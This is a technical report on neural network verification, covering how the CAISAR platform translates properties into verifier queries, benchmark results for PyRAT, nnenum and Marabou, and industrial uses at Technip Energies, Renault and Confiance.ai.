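Global robustness removes the dependence on a dataset. It compares two runs of the same network, on any x and any x′ within ε of it:

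for all x, x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε: arg maxᵢ N(x)ᵢ = arg maxᵢ N(x′)ᵢ

This property is too strong for classifiers. For example, a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two scores, x and −x, chooses the first class when x is positive and the second when x is negative. With ε = 0.1, the inputs 0.05 and −0.05 are no more than ε apart but get different classes. Every classifier that uses more than one class has such a boundary, so the property is false for practically all of them. The first CAISAR paper, by Girard-Satabin and colleagues, has an example that applies `robust_to` with ε = 0.5 to every possible input. If read literally, it would fail for the same reason.

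A condition on confidence makes the property reasonable. Softmax turns the two scores into probabilities, and the user can demand the same class only when the higher probability at x exceeds some level, say 55%. In the example, that happens only when x is more than about 0.1 away from zero. No input within 0.1 of x can then lie on the other side of the boundary, so the property holds. The choice of level matters. At 99%, the property would also be true, but only because no input meets the condition. The network's highest probability, at x = 1 or x = −1, is about 88%.

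For a network that predicts a quantity, global robustness makes sense without any such condition. It requires that nearby inputs always give outputs within a set distance of each other.

In a paper presented in November 2025, Alberti and colleagues still listed confidence-based properties as future work. The notes for version 5.0, published a month later, announce support for global robustness, while the CAISAR (2025) news page describes the same release under the heading "Confidence-based properties". The two names probably refer to the same feature.

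Support for fairness is much more limited. Girard-Satabin and colleagues wrote that users could express causal fairness and differential privacy in WhyML because both have mathematical definitions. They gave no example, and none of the release notes up to version 5.0 mentions either property. The loan example in the table compares two runs of one network, much as global robustness does, so a CAISAR user could plausibly state it. Differential privacy is harder because it limits how much one person's data can change the probabilities of a randomised procedure's results, and a verifier that bounds the outputs of a fixed network doesn't compute those probabilities.

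### How the language grew

The standard library described in the 2022 paper already had the `robust_to` predicate and a WhyML type for models, so a user only had to import them and state the goal. According to the notes OCaml publishes with the package, version 0.2 (June 2023) added the table format for labelled examples and VNN-LIB export for properties. Its manual used a new, still experimental language for models and data. Version 1.0 (December 2023) made vectors, datasets and the application of a model part of the language.

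In version 1.0, users could write a goal about several networks, but CAISAR couldn't turn it into a query for a verifier, as its developers acknowledged when they announced version 2.0 in June 2024. Version 2.0 can do this for certain patterns of goal. The developers also rewrote the ACAS Xu example with explicit scaling and contracts, and gave support vector machines the same notation as neural networks.

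Version 3.0 (January 2025) mainly changed installation and the translation to other formats. Version 4.0 (June 2025) added support for networks with low-precision integer arithmetic, which makes the equivalence goal more useful because engineers often want to compare such a network with the original. It also added vector subtraction and allowed shorter specifications. Version 5.0, the last release before the current 6.0, added global robustness.

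### Other languages, and what CAISAR cannot express

The tool most similar to CAISAR in this respect is Vehicle, a specification language by Daggitt, Wen Kokke and others. Vehicle also treats networks as functions and lets users state properties in real-world units, and its developers present it as a way to bridge the embedding gap. It goes further than CAISAR by turning properties into objectives for training networks towards satisfying them, and by exporting proved properties to Agda for use in larger proofs about the whole system.

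CAISAR's advantage over Vehicle is its choice of verifiers. It can translate a goal for nine, whereas Vehicle's developers first built it around one, Marabou. Alberti and colleagues call Vehicle's language promising but argue that such languages must be expressive and also work with a wide range of verifiers. VNN-LIB 2.0 could reduce this difference because any language that produces 2.0 queries could use every verifier that reads them. Daggitt works on both Vehicle and VNN-LIB 2.0.

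Girard-Satabin and colleagues considered DNNV the platform most similar to CAISAR. They preferred WhyML to DNNV's Python-based property language, although more engineers know Python, because other proof platforms already use WhyML and its logic has a firmer theoretical basis. However, that basis doesn't cover everything CAISAR added. Alberti and colleagues note that WhyML doesn't define the new elements, including `@@`. CAISAR's own code determines what they mean, whereas VNN-LIB 2.0 has a published definition that others can check.

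WhyML's grammar allows many goals that CAISAR can't pass on to a verifier. The most important are those with alternating quantifiers, which nest "there exists" inside "for all" or the reverse. One example, for a network that generates images of runways, is the property that for every runway position, some setting of the network produces an image of a runway in that position. A verifier searches for one counterexample, which here would be a position that no setting produces. Confirming a counterexample would require a proof about all settings, and CAISAR's queries have no way to include such a proof in the search.

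Other limits come from the verifiers. CAISAR rejects a goal about all vectors of a kind if it can't determine their length in advance. It also allows only linear arithmetic in goals, so a user can scale an input by a constant but can't multiply two inputs, as a formula for the distance between two aircraft would require. ONNX has an operator for "if ... then ... else", but few verifiers support it, so CAISAR does not use it in its translations.

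## How does CAISAR turn a property into a query that verifiers accept, and how well does it work?

CAISAR rewrites the user's goal until it has a form that most verifiers can read: one network, bounds on its inputs and linear conditions on its outputs. Anything that doesn't fit this form, such as a second network or a sum of two inputs, CAISAR moves into a new network that it builds for the purpose. The goal with two networks that the original VNN-LIB cannot express shows how this works:

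for all x₀, x₁ and ε in their permitted ranges: nn₂(nn₁(x₁), x₁ + ε) + nn₁(x₀) > 0

Suppose that x₀ and x₁ range from 0 to 1 and ε from 0 to 0.1.

### Reducing the goal to arithmetic

CAISAR uses Why3 for the first part of the translation. If the user has written the property as a program with a contract, as in the ACAS Xu specification, Why3 turns it into a logical goal that the "ensures" condition holds for the result whenever the "requires" conditions hold.

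CAISAR then evaluates everything in the goal that it can work out in advance, a step that Alberti and colleagues call interpretation. It needs this step because VNN-LIB has no datasets and no "for all". Each element that CAISAR added to WhyML has its own treatment:

- CAISAR loads the files that `read_model` and `read_dataset` name.
- A statement about every vector of length 5 becomes a statement about five separate variables.
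- A condition on every position in a vector becomes one condition per position.
- A goal about every example in a dataset becomes one statement per example. For 100 photographs and ten classes, the local robustness goal turns into 900 comparisons between scores.
- `mapi`, which applies a function to each value in a vector, becomes one expression per value. The ACAS Xu specification uses it to scale the five inputs.

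CAISAR must know each vector's length to do all this, so it rejects goals about vectors of unknown length. After interpretation, the goal contains only variables, numbers, arithmetic and applications of networks. The example goal is already in this form, so CAISAR only has to load the two networks.

### Building one network out of several

CAISAR represents models in a common form, the Neural Intermediate Representation (NIR), which is a graph without loops. Each node records an operation, the shapes of its inputs and outputs, and the type of number it uses. The operations are a subset of those in ONNX, so CAISAR can write the graph back to an ONNX file. It can build a graph from an ONNX file, a file in NNet (an older format for simple networks), or a support vector machine in a format compatible with the Python library scikit-learn. CAISAR handles boosted trees, another kind of classifier,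 separately.

Many expressions in a specification have an equivalent among the ONNX operators, and Alberti and colleagues use this to move them into the graph:

| In the specification | In the graph |
|---|---|
| A variable, or the value `v[i]` | Gather, which picks one value out of a vector |
| A vector made from separate values | Concat, which joins values together |
| Arithmetic on values | Add and similar operators |
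| `nn @@ v` | A copy of the whole graph of `nn`, with `v` as its input |

CAISAR searches the goal from the top down for expressions that VNN-LIB cannot hold. When it finds one that it can translate, it builds the corresponding nodes and puts an output of the new network in the expression's place. For the example, the new network nn₃ looks like this, with the meaning of each line on the right:

```
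a = Gather(input, 0)      x0
b = Gather(input, 1)      x1
c = Gather(input, 2)      ε
d = nn1(b)                nn1(x1)
e = Add(b, c)             x1 + ε
f = Concat(d, e)          the two inputs of nn2
g = nn2(f)                nn2(nn1(x1), x1 + ε)
h = nn1(a)                nn1(x0)
output = Add(g, h)        the whole left-hand side
```

The lines for d, g and h each stand for a complete network, whose nodes CAISAR copies into the new graph. The goal is now nn₃(x₀, x₁, ε) > 0, which concerns a single network with three inputs and one output. CAISAR saves nn₃ as an ONNX file and writes the rest in VNN-LIB, negated as usual:

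```
(assert (and (>= X0 0.0) (<= X0 1.0)))   ; x0
(assert (and (>= X1 0.0) (<= X1 1.0)))   ; x1
(assert (and (>= X2 0.0) (<= X2 0.1)))   ; ε
(assert (<= Y0 0.0))
```

An unmodified verifier can try this query if it supports the operators in the new graph. CEA-List's summary of the research, *Verification of neural networks*, describes the idea as adding part of the formal description to the program itself.

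The new network, nn₃, is larger than either original. It contains one copy of nn₂ and two of nn₁, because nn₁ occurs twice in the goal. If nn₁ and nn₂ had 300 ReLU units each, nn₃ would have 900.

When a goal compares two networks, CAISAR combines them into one new network that gives both the same input and subtracts their outputs. The only condition left outside the new network is that the difference lies between −δ and δ, where δ is the largest difference the user allows.

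CAISAR cannot move every kind of expression. In one revision of the code on Frama-C's server, conditionals and logical connectives inside an expression produce a "not implemented yet" message, and a quantifier produces an error.

The rewriting means that users have to trust CAISAR as well as the verifier. If CAISAR built the wrong nn₃, a sound verifier would prove the wrong statement, and a second verifier given the same file would probably produce the same result. Such mistakes can happen. The version 5.0 notes in OCaml's package documentation list a fix for a bug in the conversion from NNet to ONNX, but don't describe its effects. Since version 2.0, users can save the new network with the option `--onnx-out-dir`. They can then run it and the original networks on thousands of sample inputs and compare the results, which would expose a gross error.

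### Support vector machines as graphs

A support vector machine (SVM) decides between two classes by comparing the input with stored examples, called support vectors. It computes

Σⱼ cⱼ K(x, Sⱼ) + i

where Sⱼ are the support vectors of both classes, K is a function called the kernel that measures how similar x is to each of them, cⱼ are coefficients from training (with a minus sign for the second class) and i is a constant. A positive result means the first class and a negative one the second.

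With more than two classes, an SVM often decides between every pair of them, and each class scores one point for every pair it wins. Ten classes make 45 pairs, and each class scores between 0 and 9 points. With three classes, all three tie at one point if class 1 beats class 2, class 2 beats class 3 and class 3 beats class 1. A robustness goal that only requires the true class to score at least as high as the others would hold in this tie.

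The graph's three stages follow the same order. The first computes the kernel values, the second computes the result for each pair and checks whether it is positive, and the third adds up the points. CAISAR supports linear and polynomial kernels, and version 5.0 (December 2025) added the radial basis function, which depends on the distance between x and the support vector.

The team promised this translation in its June 2024 announcement of version 2.0 and delivered it a year later in version 4.0. Until then, CAISAR verified SVMs mainly with SAVer, a verifier built only for them. Now it can also send an SVM to its network verifiers. It can join an SVM to a network in one graph as well, which suits systems where an SVM makes the final decision from a network's outputs.

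### The supported tools

Alberti and colleagues name nine tools. PyRAT, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and nnenum analyse neural networks, and SAVer analyses SVMs. AIMOS is the testing tool used to check the ACAS Xu networks for symmetry. The other three, cvc5, Z3 and Alt-Ergo, are general-purpose SMT solvers, so CAISAR translates the network itself into a formula in their common language, SMT-LIB. VNN-LIB uses a subset of the same language.

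According to OCaml's copy of the documentation, a developer who wants to add another tool writes a driver, a file that lists what the tool supports and how to read its output, and adds a record with the command that starts the tool. If no existing translation fits, the developer must also write a printer, the code that puts the goal into the tool's input format.

Users choose the verifier by naming it in the command that starts a verification. Girard-Satabin and colleagues had wanted CAISAR to pick a suitable verifier and to learn from past problems which one works best. Three years later, Alberti and colleagues were still developing rules for suggesting a verifier and its settings. CAISAR can run several verifiers on one goal and report which succeeded.

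The settings matter too. The configuration file in CAISAR's code includes a separate PyRAT set-up for ACAS Xu in real-world units.

### ACAS Xu in real-world units

The first of three published tests of CAISAR measured the overhead of its rewriting. Alberti and colleagues ran four verifiers on two versions of each of the ten ACAS Xu properties, checking each property on one network. One version used the network's own scaled values, as Marabou's files do. The other stated the property in feet and feet per second, and CAISAR built the scaling into the network. The two versions mean the same thing, so a verifier should never prove one and refute the other.

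Most runs that failed to finish stopped after slightly more than four minutes. The table shows how many of the ten properties each verifier gave an answer on. Marabou appears twice because users can run it directly or through its Python wrapper, maraboupy.

| Verifier | Scaled values | Real-world units |
|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 10 | 7 (3 crashes) |
| PyRAT | 6 | 2 (8 timeouts) |
| Marabou | 7 (1 crash) | 0 (10 crashes) |
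| maraboupy | 8, of which 1 wrong | 4, all apparently wrong |

PyRAT never gave conflicting answers for the two versions of a property, but it proved only properties 1 and 2 in real-world units, compared with 1, 2, 4, 6, 9 and 10 in scaled values. nnenum gave the same answer in both versions whenever it finished, and its crashes came from a known bug in its ONNX parser. Marabou crashed on every property in real-world units because it does not support the Concat operator, which CAISAR's method requires.

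PyRAT did poorly in scaled values, leaving 4 of 10 properties open after four minutes. In the tests by Lemesle and colleagues, it left at most 8 of 186 open with input splitting and a shorter time limit. The machine, the version of PyRAT or its settings may explain the difference, or the ten may include several of the hardest properties.

### The Marabou discrepancy

The wrapper's answers are more troubling than the timeouts. In real-world units, it reported counterexamples to properties 4, 5, 9 and 10, although nnenum proved all four in the same form. The wrapper itself proved properties 4, 5 and 9 in scaled values. For property 10, it reported a counterexample in scaled values too, while Marabou, PyRAT and nnenum all reported a proof.

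Rounding may explain part of this. On property 10, the wrapper issued warnings that its floating-point arithmetic was losing accuracy, and CAISAR writes its specifications in 64-bit numbers, whereas the ACAS Xu networks use 32-bit. But Alberti and colleagues also found that the wrapper and the plain solver treat ONNX files differently, since the wrapper accepts more operators. They reported the problem to Marabou's developers. Marabou's *Issues* page lists a similar, earlier discrepancy between its C++ and Python readers of ONNX files, which Daggitt reported in February 2024.

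False counterexamples are less dangerous than false proofs, because running the original network once exposes them. They still waste an engineer's time, and a program that reads a network wrongly could also produce a false proof. CAISAR made the fault easy to notice by sending one specification to several tools, which would otherwise have needed separate files. Since nnenum produced proofs, a mistake in CAISAR's translation is an unlikely cause.

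### SVMs compared with a specialised tool

The second test checks the translation of SVMs. Alberti and colleagues took a linear-kernel SVM that SAVer's developers had trained to recognise handwritten digits and published, and checked whether it was locally robust on ten images. PyRAT, run on the graph that CAISAR had built, gave the same results as SAVer on all ten. The SVM was robust on eight images and not on the other two.

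The agreement is good evidence that the translation works for linear kernels. But ten images are a small sample, and the test does not cover the other two kernels.

PyRAT took 18.6 to 22.0 seconds per image through CAISAR, and SAVer took 35 to 53 milliseconds. Alberti and colleagues describe the difference as about two orders of magnitude, but PyRAT took 350 to 546 times as long as SAVer, or about 450 times as long on average.

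The problem is an easy one. With a linear kernel, the result for each pair of classes is a linear function w·x + i of the image. Its lowest value over all changes of up to ε per pixel is exactly

w·x₀ + i − ε Σₖ|wₖ|

where x₀ is the original image. If the true class wins all nine of its pairs at this lowest value, the image is robust, and checking that takes nine short sums. PyRAT instead works through a graph of the support vectors, comparisons and points. Its running time hardly varied between images and did not depend on whether the image was robust, which suggests that most of it went on fixed costs, such as starting the program and processing the graph, rather than on a search.

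SAVer can only check robustness, and Alberti and colleagues write that it no longer seems to be under active development. An engineer who only needs to check the robustness of an SVM should still try SAVer first, and can do so through CAISAR, which supports it.

### Goals with two networks

The third test uses the kind of goal that motivated the rewriting. In the first goal, one network's output is the input of a second, and the second must still choose the right class when the first network's input changes slightly. PyRAT and nnenum both timed out after an hour. The Marabou wrapper returned "invalid", which Alberti and colleagues think most likely means that it found a counterexample. Given the wrapper's record on ACAS Xu, that answer needs checking. Plain Marabou could not run the query because it does not support all the operators in the new network.

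The second goal compares the outputs of two networks over their whole input domain, and every verifier timed out.

The running example shows why comparisons are hard for PyRAT, even with tiny networks. Suppose a user compares the network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with an exact copy of itself, y′. The difference is always 0. In the zonotope analysis, the copy's two ReLU units get noise symbols of their own, e₅ and e₆:

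y = 1 + e₁ + ½e₃ + ½e₄

y′ = 1 + e₁ + ½e₅ + ½e₆

y − y′ = ½e₃ + ½e₄ − ½e₅ − ½e₆

The e₁ terms cancel because both networks receive the same input, but the other terms do not. The computed difference ranges from −2 to 2, which is too wide to prove a limit of 0.125. Constrained zonotopes give the same range. When x₁ and x₂ are both 0, the triangle around each ReLU allows any output from 0 to 1, so the analysis cannot exclude y = 2 and y′ = 0.

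PyRAT can still prove the property by splitting, but it needs thin bands everywhere in the domain that some unit's input changes sign. With ReLU splitting, it would treat the four units as independent and face up to 16 combinations, although each unit always behaves like its twin. The merged graph does not record which units correspond. Two copies of a 300-unit network would have 600 units. A compressed network differs slightly from its original, so the matching is not exact, but most pairs of corresponding units will usually behave alike.

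### Where the extra time goes

Alberti and colleagues attribute the slowdown on ACAS Xu to the shape of the new nodes. CAISAR uses one-dimensional nodes that handle each input value separately, but verifiers are fastest when they process many values in one operation. Scaling the five ACAS Xu inputs as a vector takes one subtraction and one division. Scaling them separately takes five Gathers, five subtractions, five divisions and a Concat, or 16 operations in total. The same method would need 9,217 operations for a 32-by-32-pixel colour image.

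The measured times suggest that this is only part of the explanation. The table shows the six properties that PyRAT proved in scaled values.

| Property | PyRAT, scaled | PyRAT, real-world units | nnenum, scaled | nnenum, real-world units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 19 | 38 | 4 | crash |
| 4 | 25 | timeout (246) | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 156 | timeout (426) | 7 | crash |
| 9 | 61 | timeout (246) | 6 | 9 |
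| 10 | 13 | timeout (246) | 4 | 5 |

With the extra nodes, PyRAT took twice as long on property 2 and at least 19 times as long on property 10, which had been the quicker of the two. If the nodes only added a fixed amount of work to each analysis, they would have slowed both properties by a similar factor. The scaling should not make the bounds looser, because zonotopes handle linear steps exactly. In theory, it should not change which input PyRAT splits either, because ReCIPH's score multiplies an input's width by its slope, and changing the units raises one by the same factor as it lowers the other. PyRAT may have had to split the inputs into many more pieces for some other reason, but Alberti and colleagues don't report how many analyses it ran.

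nnenum's times hardly changed, so the edited networks are not inherently much harder to verify. An earlier version of the paper by Alberti and colleagues called PyRAT's overhead moderate, whereas the later one says that it causes many timeouts. They also leave open how much of a specification should go into the network, because every expression that CAISAR moves makes the goal easier to write and the query harder to solve.

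Later releases have not clearly solved the problem, and the release notes up to version 5.0 list no fix for the overhead. Version 4.0, from June 2025, improved the handling of vector operations, but the stated purpose was to make specifications shorter. Version 5.0 added an option, `prover-precision`, that trades precision against speed for every supported verifier. This could help with some timeouts, but it doesn't remove the extra nodes. The published timings predate both version 5.0 and the current 6.0.

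Until that changes, a PyRAT user may get better results on a hard ACAS Xu property by scaling the values by hand and stating the property in those scaled values, though this reintroduces the embedding gap.

### Is it useful to state a property that no verifier can prove?

CAISAR's richer goals, however well written, are of little use to an engineer who needs evidence about a product if verifiers time out on them. Nobody has published a proof of either two-network goal, and the only verifier that returned an answer is the one whose counterexamples are in doubt. Alberti and colleagues don't give the sizes of the networks, so it is unclear whether the goals are out of reach or the test cases were too large. Success on a pair of very small networks would have shown that the method works from start to finish, whereas the timeouts show only that PyRAT and nnenum could read the files.

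Alberti and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend heavily on the verifier, but they want to encourage verifier developers to aim for such properties in future versions. They compare this with the history of ordinary software verification, which began with tools for simple properties and later produced platforms like Why3 that break a large property into smaller ones.

Some evidence supports this. Katz and colleagues published the ACAS Xu properties in 2017 as a challenge for a new kind of tool, and by 2026 three verifiers could settle all 186 queries in the competition's version. The VNN-LIB 2.0 standard also moves in this direction by allowing several networks in one query. But ACAS Xu became a useful target because anyone could download the networks and some tool could already solve part of the set, so two goals that no verifier has reliably settled are a weaker incentive for tool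 developers.

The new standard could also reduce the need for CAISAR's merged networks. A 2.0 query can state that two networks share a structure, and merging them hides this from the verifier. CAISAR's release notes up to version 5.0 don't mention a way to export goals in the new format.

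## What have the tools verified for industry?

CEA-List lists applications of PyRAT at Technip Energies, Renault and Airbus. Lemesle and colleagues add a set of image classifiers from Confiance.ai, the French programme that also produced CAISAR. Among the three companies, there are published results only for Technip Energies' network and Airbus's ACAS Xu networks. There are no public figures for PyRAT's work on Renault's images, and only two percentages for the Confiance.ai classifiers.

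### Mooring lines at Technip Energies

Lines anchored to the seabed hold a floating offshore platform in place by pulling on it from several sides. If one line breaks, the others drag the platform away from that line's anchor to a new resting position, and they carry more load. The operator wants to know quickly because a second break is now more likely. One way to detect a break is to combine tilt sensors on each line with measurements of the platform's position, as a commercial system unrelated to PyRAT does on the Goliat platform. CoreMarine's *DNV Approval Granted for Line Failure Detection* gives the system's maximum time to confirm a failure as 24 hours.

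Technip Energies' approach uses a neural network with seven inputs, three layers of 25 ReLU units and five outputs, one for each class. Lemesle and colleagues trace it to a 2018 conference paper by Djoni Sidarta, Jim O'Sullivan and Ho-Joon Lim on detecting mooring damage. According to CEA, the company wanted assurance that its networks would work correctly, cope with imprecise sensor data and resist cyberattacks.

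The published results address mainly the first of these. PyRAT proved four properties, which Lemesle and colleagues describe as functional, "with large possible input variations". They don't state the properties, name the seven inputs or list the five classes, so the physical meaning of the proofs is not public.

The physics suggests what such properties could look like. These two examples are invented:

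- If the platform is within 2 metres of its expected position, then at any permitted load and in any permitted sea state, the class "no failure" has the highest score.
- If the platform is at least 10 metres further south than its load and the weather explain, the class "northern line failed" has the highest score.

The first would rule out false alarms in normal conditions and the second would rule out a missed failure. An operator would value them very differently, because a false alarm leads to an unneeded inspection, while a missed failure can lead to the loss of the platform. Without the wording, nobody outside the project can tell which kind of mistake the four proofs exclude.

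The published counts of unstable ReLU units show that the regions were wide. Depending on the property, PyRAT's first pass found 45 to 75 of the 75 units unstable, whereas a small box around one set of sensor readings would normally leave many units stable. The proofs therefore cover far more than small sensor errors around a few known situations, and they are more like the ACAS Xu properties than local robustness.

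The four properties also differed in difficulty. With zonotopes and input splitting, the second took 10,113 analyses, more than twice as many as the other three combined.

The result looks solid, since PyRAT reached the same four answers by three different methods. But all three depend on PyRAT reading the network and the properties correctly. An outsider would need both to repeat the check with another verifier, and Lemesle and colleagues publish neither, though they do give running times and numbers of analyses.

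On the sigmoid version of the network that Durand tested, PyRAT refuted at least one of the properties that CEA tried on this application, which is also useful to an engineer.

### Weld photographs at Renault

Renault's case concerns quality control on the production line, where cameras photograph welds and a classifier judges from each photograph whether the weld is good. CEA-List names all three of its tools in connection with this work, but on different pages and in very different amounts of detail.

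Of these tools, only AIMOS (AI Metamorphism Observing Software), a testing tool, has a described experiment. CEA-List's *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?* describes a test of several models on photographs of rear-axle welds. The team automatically produced copies of the photographs with different levels of blur and exposure. AIMOS then measured how stable each model's answers were while the degradation stayed within preset limits, and the team ranked the models by stability. CEA-List says Renault planned to build the software into its quality control process. The article gives no scores for the models. Lemesle, Varasse, Chihani and Tachet also published a workshop paper on the tool in 2023, *AIMOS: Metamorphic testing of AI*, subtitled "An industrial application".

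For PyRAT, CEA-List's page on the 2024 competition has one line, "Image-based weld robustness assessment on an automotive manufacturing line", without the network, the size of change or the number of images proved. CEA-List's *AI robustness and safety characterization software* mentions a weld inspection case at Renault among CAISAR's deployments but gives no result. According to CEA, then, the work used both PyRAT and AIMOS, but the public account contains only tests. That PyRAT proved anything about Renault's welds is an inference from a list of use cases.

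It is also unclear how close any of this work came to being used in factories. In 2025 Confiance.ai ran a public competition for weld classifiers with Renault's support. According to IRT SystemX's *Kick-off of the Welding Quality Detection Challenge Confiance.ai* (2025), entrants could win up to €4,000 for models that judged welds from production-line photographs. The competition's page, *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, explains that a human operator still inspected the welding seams of car bodies, partly for legal reasons. Those may not be the rear-axle welds of the AIMOS test, but Renault was evidently still looking for better models.

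### How a test differs from a proof

AIMOS uses metamorphic testing, a method that software engineers have used for decades. The user specifies a change to the input and how the output should change in response. For example, slightly blurring a photograph should not change its predicted class, and mirroring an aircraft encounter should change "left" to "right". AIMOS generates the changed inputs, runs the model on both versions, and counts how often the expected relation holds. This test doesn't require knowing the right answer for either input.

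In the mirroring test on the ACAS Xu networks, 42 of the 45 were more than 95% stable, and the other three were between 60% and 70%. These rates are a clear warning about those three networks, but they are not a proof about the other 42.

A toy weld classifier shows what can slip through. Let c be a brightness factor applied to one photograph, where 1 leaves it unchanged, and suppose that the classifier calls the weld good when the following number is positive:

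m = ReLU(c − 0.95) + ReLU(0.95 − c) − 0.02

A test at five brightness levels gives these values:

| c | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

All five are positive, so the classifier scores 100%. Yet it rejects the same weld for every c between 0.93 and 0.97. A verifier run on the whole range from 0.8 to 1.2 could not return "proved", and a verifier that is complete for ReLU networks would eventually find a counterexample such as c = 0.95.

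In *Characterizing AI Trustworthiness through Formal and Empirical Methods*, Chihani explains that PyRAT reasons about an enclosure of the model's behaviour, while AIMOS generates test inputs and evaluates the relation on them. CEA-List blurs this distinction a little by writing that AIMOS "leverages formal methods" to make testing easier. The user states the relation formally, but the evidence comes from samples.

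Testing has advantages for a company in Renault's position. AIMOS needs no access to the inside of a model, so it works on image classifiers, time series, tabular data and support vector machines. It can apply any change to a photograph that a program can make. It also ranks models, which Renault needed to choose between candidates. A verifier's verdict is much less useful for that choice, since every candidate might fail a strict property on some image, and a result of "false" doesn't show whether failures are common or rare.

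The two methods also usually cover different changes to an image. In a local robustness property, ε typically lets each pixel change by only a few of the 255 brightness steps. Blur barely changes smooth areas but can halve the brightness of a pixel at a sharp edge. A box wide enough to include that would let every pixel change by half its range, and no useful classifier is robust to that. A proof of local robustness at a small ε is therefore no evidence that a classifier can handle images from a badly focused camera.

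Blur and exposure can be put in a form that a verifier accepts, though. For a fixed photograph x₀, changing the exposure gives c·x₀, and a partial blur can be written as

x′ = (1 − s)x₀ + s·b, with s between 0 and 1

where b is the fully blurred copy. Both are linear in a single number, so an engineer can add a layer to the front of the network that takes only c or s as its input. The verifier then has a problem with one input instead of many thousands, which suits input splitting very well. (Cutting off values above the maximum brightness takes extra ReLU units, and the formula covers mixtures of two images, which is only an approximation to a lens going gradually out of focus.) CEA-List describes nothing of this kind for Renault.

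### Large images in Confiance.ai

Confiance.ai brought together companies such as Airbus, Renault, Safran, Thales and Valeo with CEA and other research institutes. IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024) reports that the founding members presented a shared method and a catalogue of software components in March 2024. The programme gave PyRAT's developers a chance to try proofs on images of industrial size. Lemesle and colleagues remark that 224 by 224 pixels is considered small in that setting.

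A colour image of that size is large for a verifier. It has 150,528 input values, 49 times as many as each small photograph in PyRAT's published CIFAR-100 tests. If PyRAT gave each value its own noise symbol and stored every generator, the starting zonotope alone would have about 23 billion entries and take up some 90 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers. Nearly all of these entries are zero at first, but each layer makes more of them nonzero. To attempt such networks, Lemesle and colleagues had to cut PyRAT's memory use and move the computation to graphics cards, where its sound mode is not available.

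The networks had also been specially trained to make them easier to verify. They reached 95% accuracy, and PyRAT proved more than 90% of the test set "locally robust to small perturbation". Lemesle and colleagues cite a Confiance.ai document of March 2024, *Benchmark for abstract interpretation training*, for this result. They do not give the size of the perturbation or name the dataset, so it is unclear whether the figure concerns Renault's welds.

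The missing size, ε, matters more than any other detail, because the proportion of robust images can only fall as ε grows. If ε is 0, every image is locally robust and the score is 100%. If ε is large enough to turn any image into any other, only a network that always gives the same answer passes. Without ε, "more than 90%" could be a strong result or a trivial one.

By 2024 the best methods could prove that a network was both correct and robust on just over 62% of the images in CIFAR-10, a public dataset of small photographs in ten classes, for changes of up to 2/255. On much simpler images of handwritten digits, they could prove this for more than 93%, with changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A score above 90% on images 49 times the size of CIFAR-10's therefore suggests an easy task, a very small ε, or both. An easy task is quite plausible in industry, where photographs from a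 fixed factory camera vary far less than everyday photographs and there may be only two classes.

Local robustness ignores the true label, so a misclassified image can still be provably robust. The paper does not give the percentage of images that are both correctly classified and provably robust. If 95% are classified correctly and 90% are provably robust, anywhere from 85% to 90% could be both.

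The programme's wider publications add little about what the tools have verified for industry. In *On the Formal Robustness Evaluation for AI-based Industrial Systems* (2024), Khedher, Awadid, Lemesle, Chihani and colleagues recommend that companies first try to prove a network's robustness, use adversarial attacks where proof is infeasible, and then strengthen any network that fails. They survey methods for each stage but leave applying them to real industrial cases for future work.

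### Training a network to be easier to verify

The special training behind the 90% figure is usually called certified training. According to *CTBench*, by Mao, Balauca and Vechev, proof methods are powerful but do not scale to large networks, and some networks are easier to certify than others, so it helps to train networks to be easy to certify. Lemesle and colleagues cite a 2020 version by Mirman, Singh and Vechev.

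Ordinary training shows the network a photograph, compares its scores with the right answer, and nudges the weights to reduce the error. Certified training adds an abstract interpretation to every such step:

1. Put a box of size ε around the photograph.
2. Compute bounds on every layer's values for the whole box, as a verifier would.
3. Build the worst set of scores the bounds allow, with the lowest score for the correct class and the highest for each of the others.
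4. Compute the error on those scores and adjust the weights to reduce it, often together with the ordinary error.

This works because the bounds are themselves simple functions of the weights. For a box with centre c and half-width r, the box domain's rule for a linear layer gives

centre Wc + B and half-width |W|r

where |W| is the weight matrix with all minus signs removed. Training can therefore see which weights are making the box too wide and shrink them.

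Two small networks show the effect. Both have one input x and two hidden units that each compute ReLU(x). The first outputs 5 times one unit minus 4 times the other, and the second outputs half of each. They compute the same function, so ordinary training doesn't favor either. If x lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the correct class wins when the output is above 0.5, the box domain bounds the first network's output by [0.1, 1.9] and the second's by [0.9, 1.1]. These bounds prove only that the second network is correct for every x in that range, and the worst-case error in certified training pushes the weights towards it.

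Zonotopes would bound both networks exactly on that interval, because the units are stable and their errors cancel. The training still helps zonotopes on the interval [−0.1, 0.1], where both units are unstable and each gets a band with its own noise symbol and a half-width of 0.025. The two bands add an uncertainty of (5 + 4) × 0.025 = 0.225 to the first network's output, but only 0.025 to the second's. Durand notes more generally that over-approximations tend to be imprecise for networks trained without any robustness goal.

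Computing the bounds takes about as much work as running the network two more times, so each training step takes roughly three times as much work. A company also has to choose ε before training, and may have to train again if its requirements change. The main drawback is that the verified network is a new one, so an engineer who already has a tested classifier gets no proof about it and has to test the replacement.

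Accuracy usually falls as well. Where two photographs with different correct labels are less than 2ε apart, their boxes overlap, and no network can be right and robust on both. Box bounds are also loose, so training against them penalises networks that are robust but hard to prove robust. Newer methods try to reduce this loss of accuracy. Durand describes one, SABR, which finds an adversarial example near the photograph and computes bounds only for a smaller box around that point. These bounds don't cover the whole region, so more of the verification has to be done after training.

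Lemesle and colleagues report 95% accuracy for the specially trained networks but give no figure for the same networks after ordinary training, so it is unknown how much accuracy Confiance.ai gave up. If ordinary training would have reached 96%, the loss was small, but if it would have reached 99%, the company accepted five times as many mistakes on ordinary images in exchange for robustness to changes of an undisclosed size.

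### Research projects: money and use

CEA's pages and papers also mention several public research projects, each of which may have funded the tool, used it, or both.

| Project | Pays for PyRAT, according to Lemesle and colleagues | Use that CEA's researchers describe |
|---|---|---|
| TRUMPET (European Union) | Yes | Checking local robustness of medical networks |
| AINCEPTION (European Defence Fund) | Yes | None |
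| DeepGreen (France) | Yes | Planned work on embedded networks |
| SAIF (France) | Not listed | Research on new methods |

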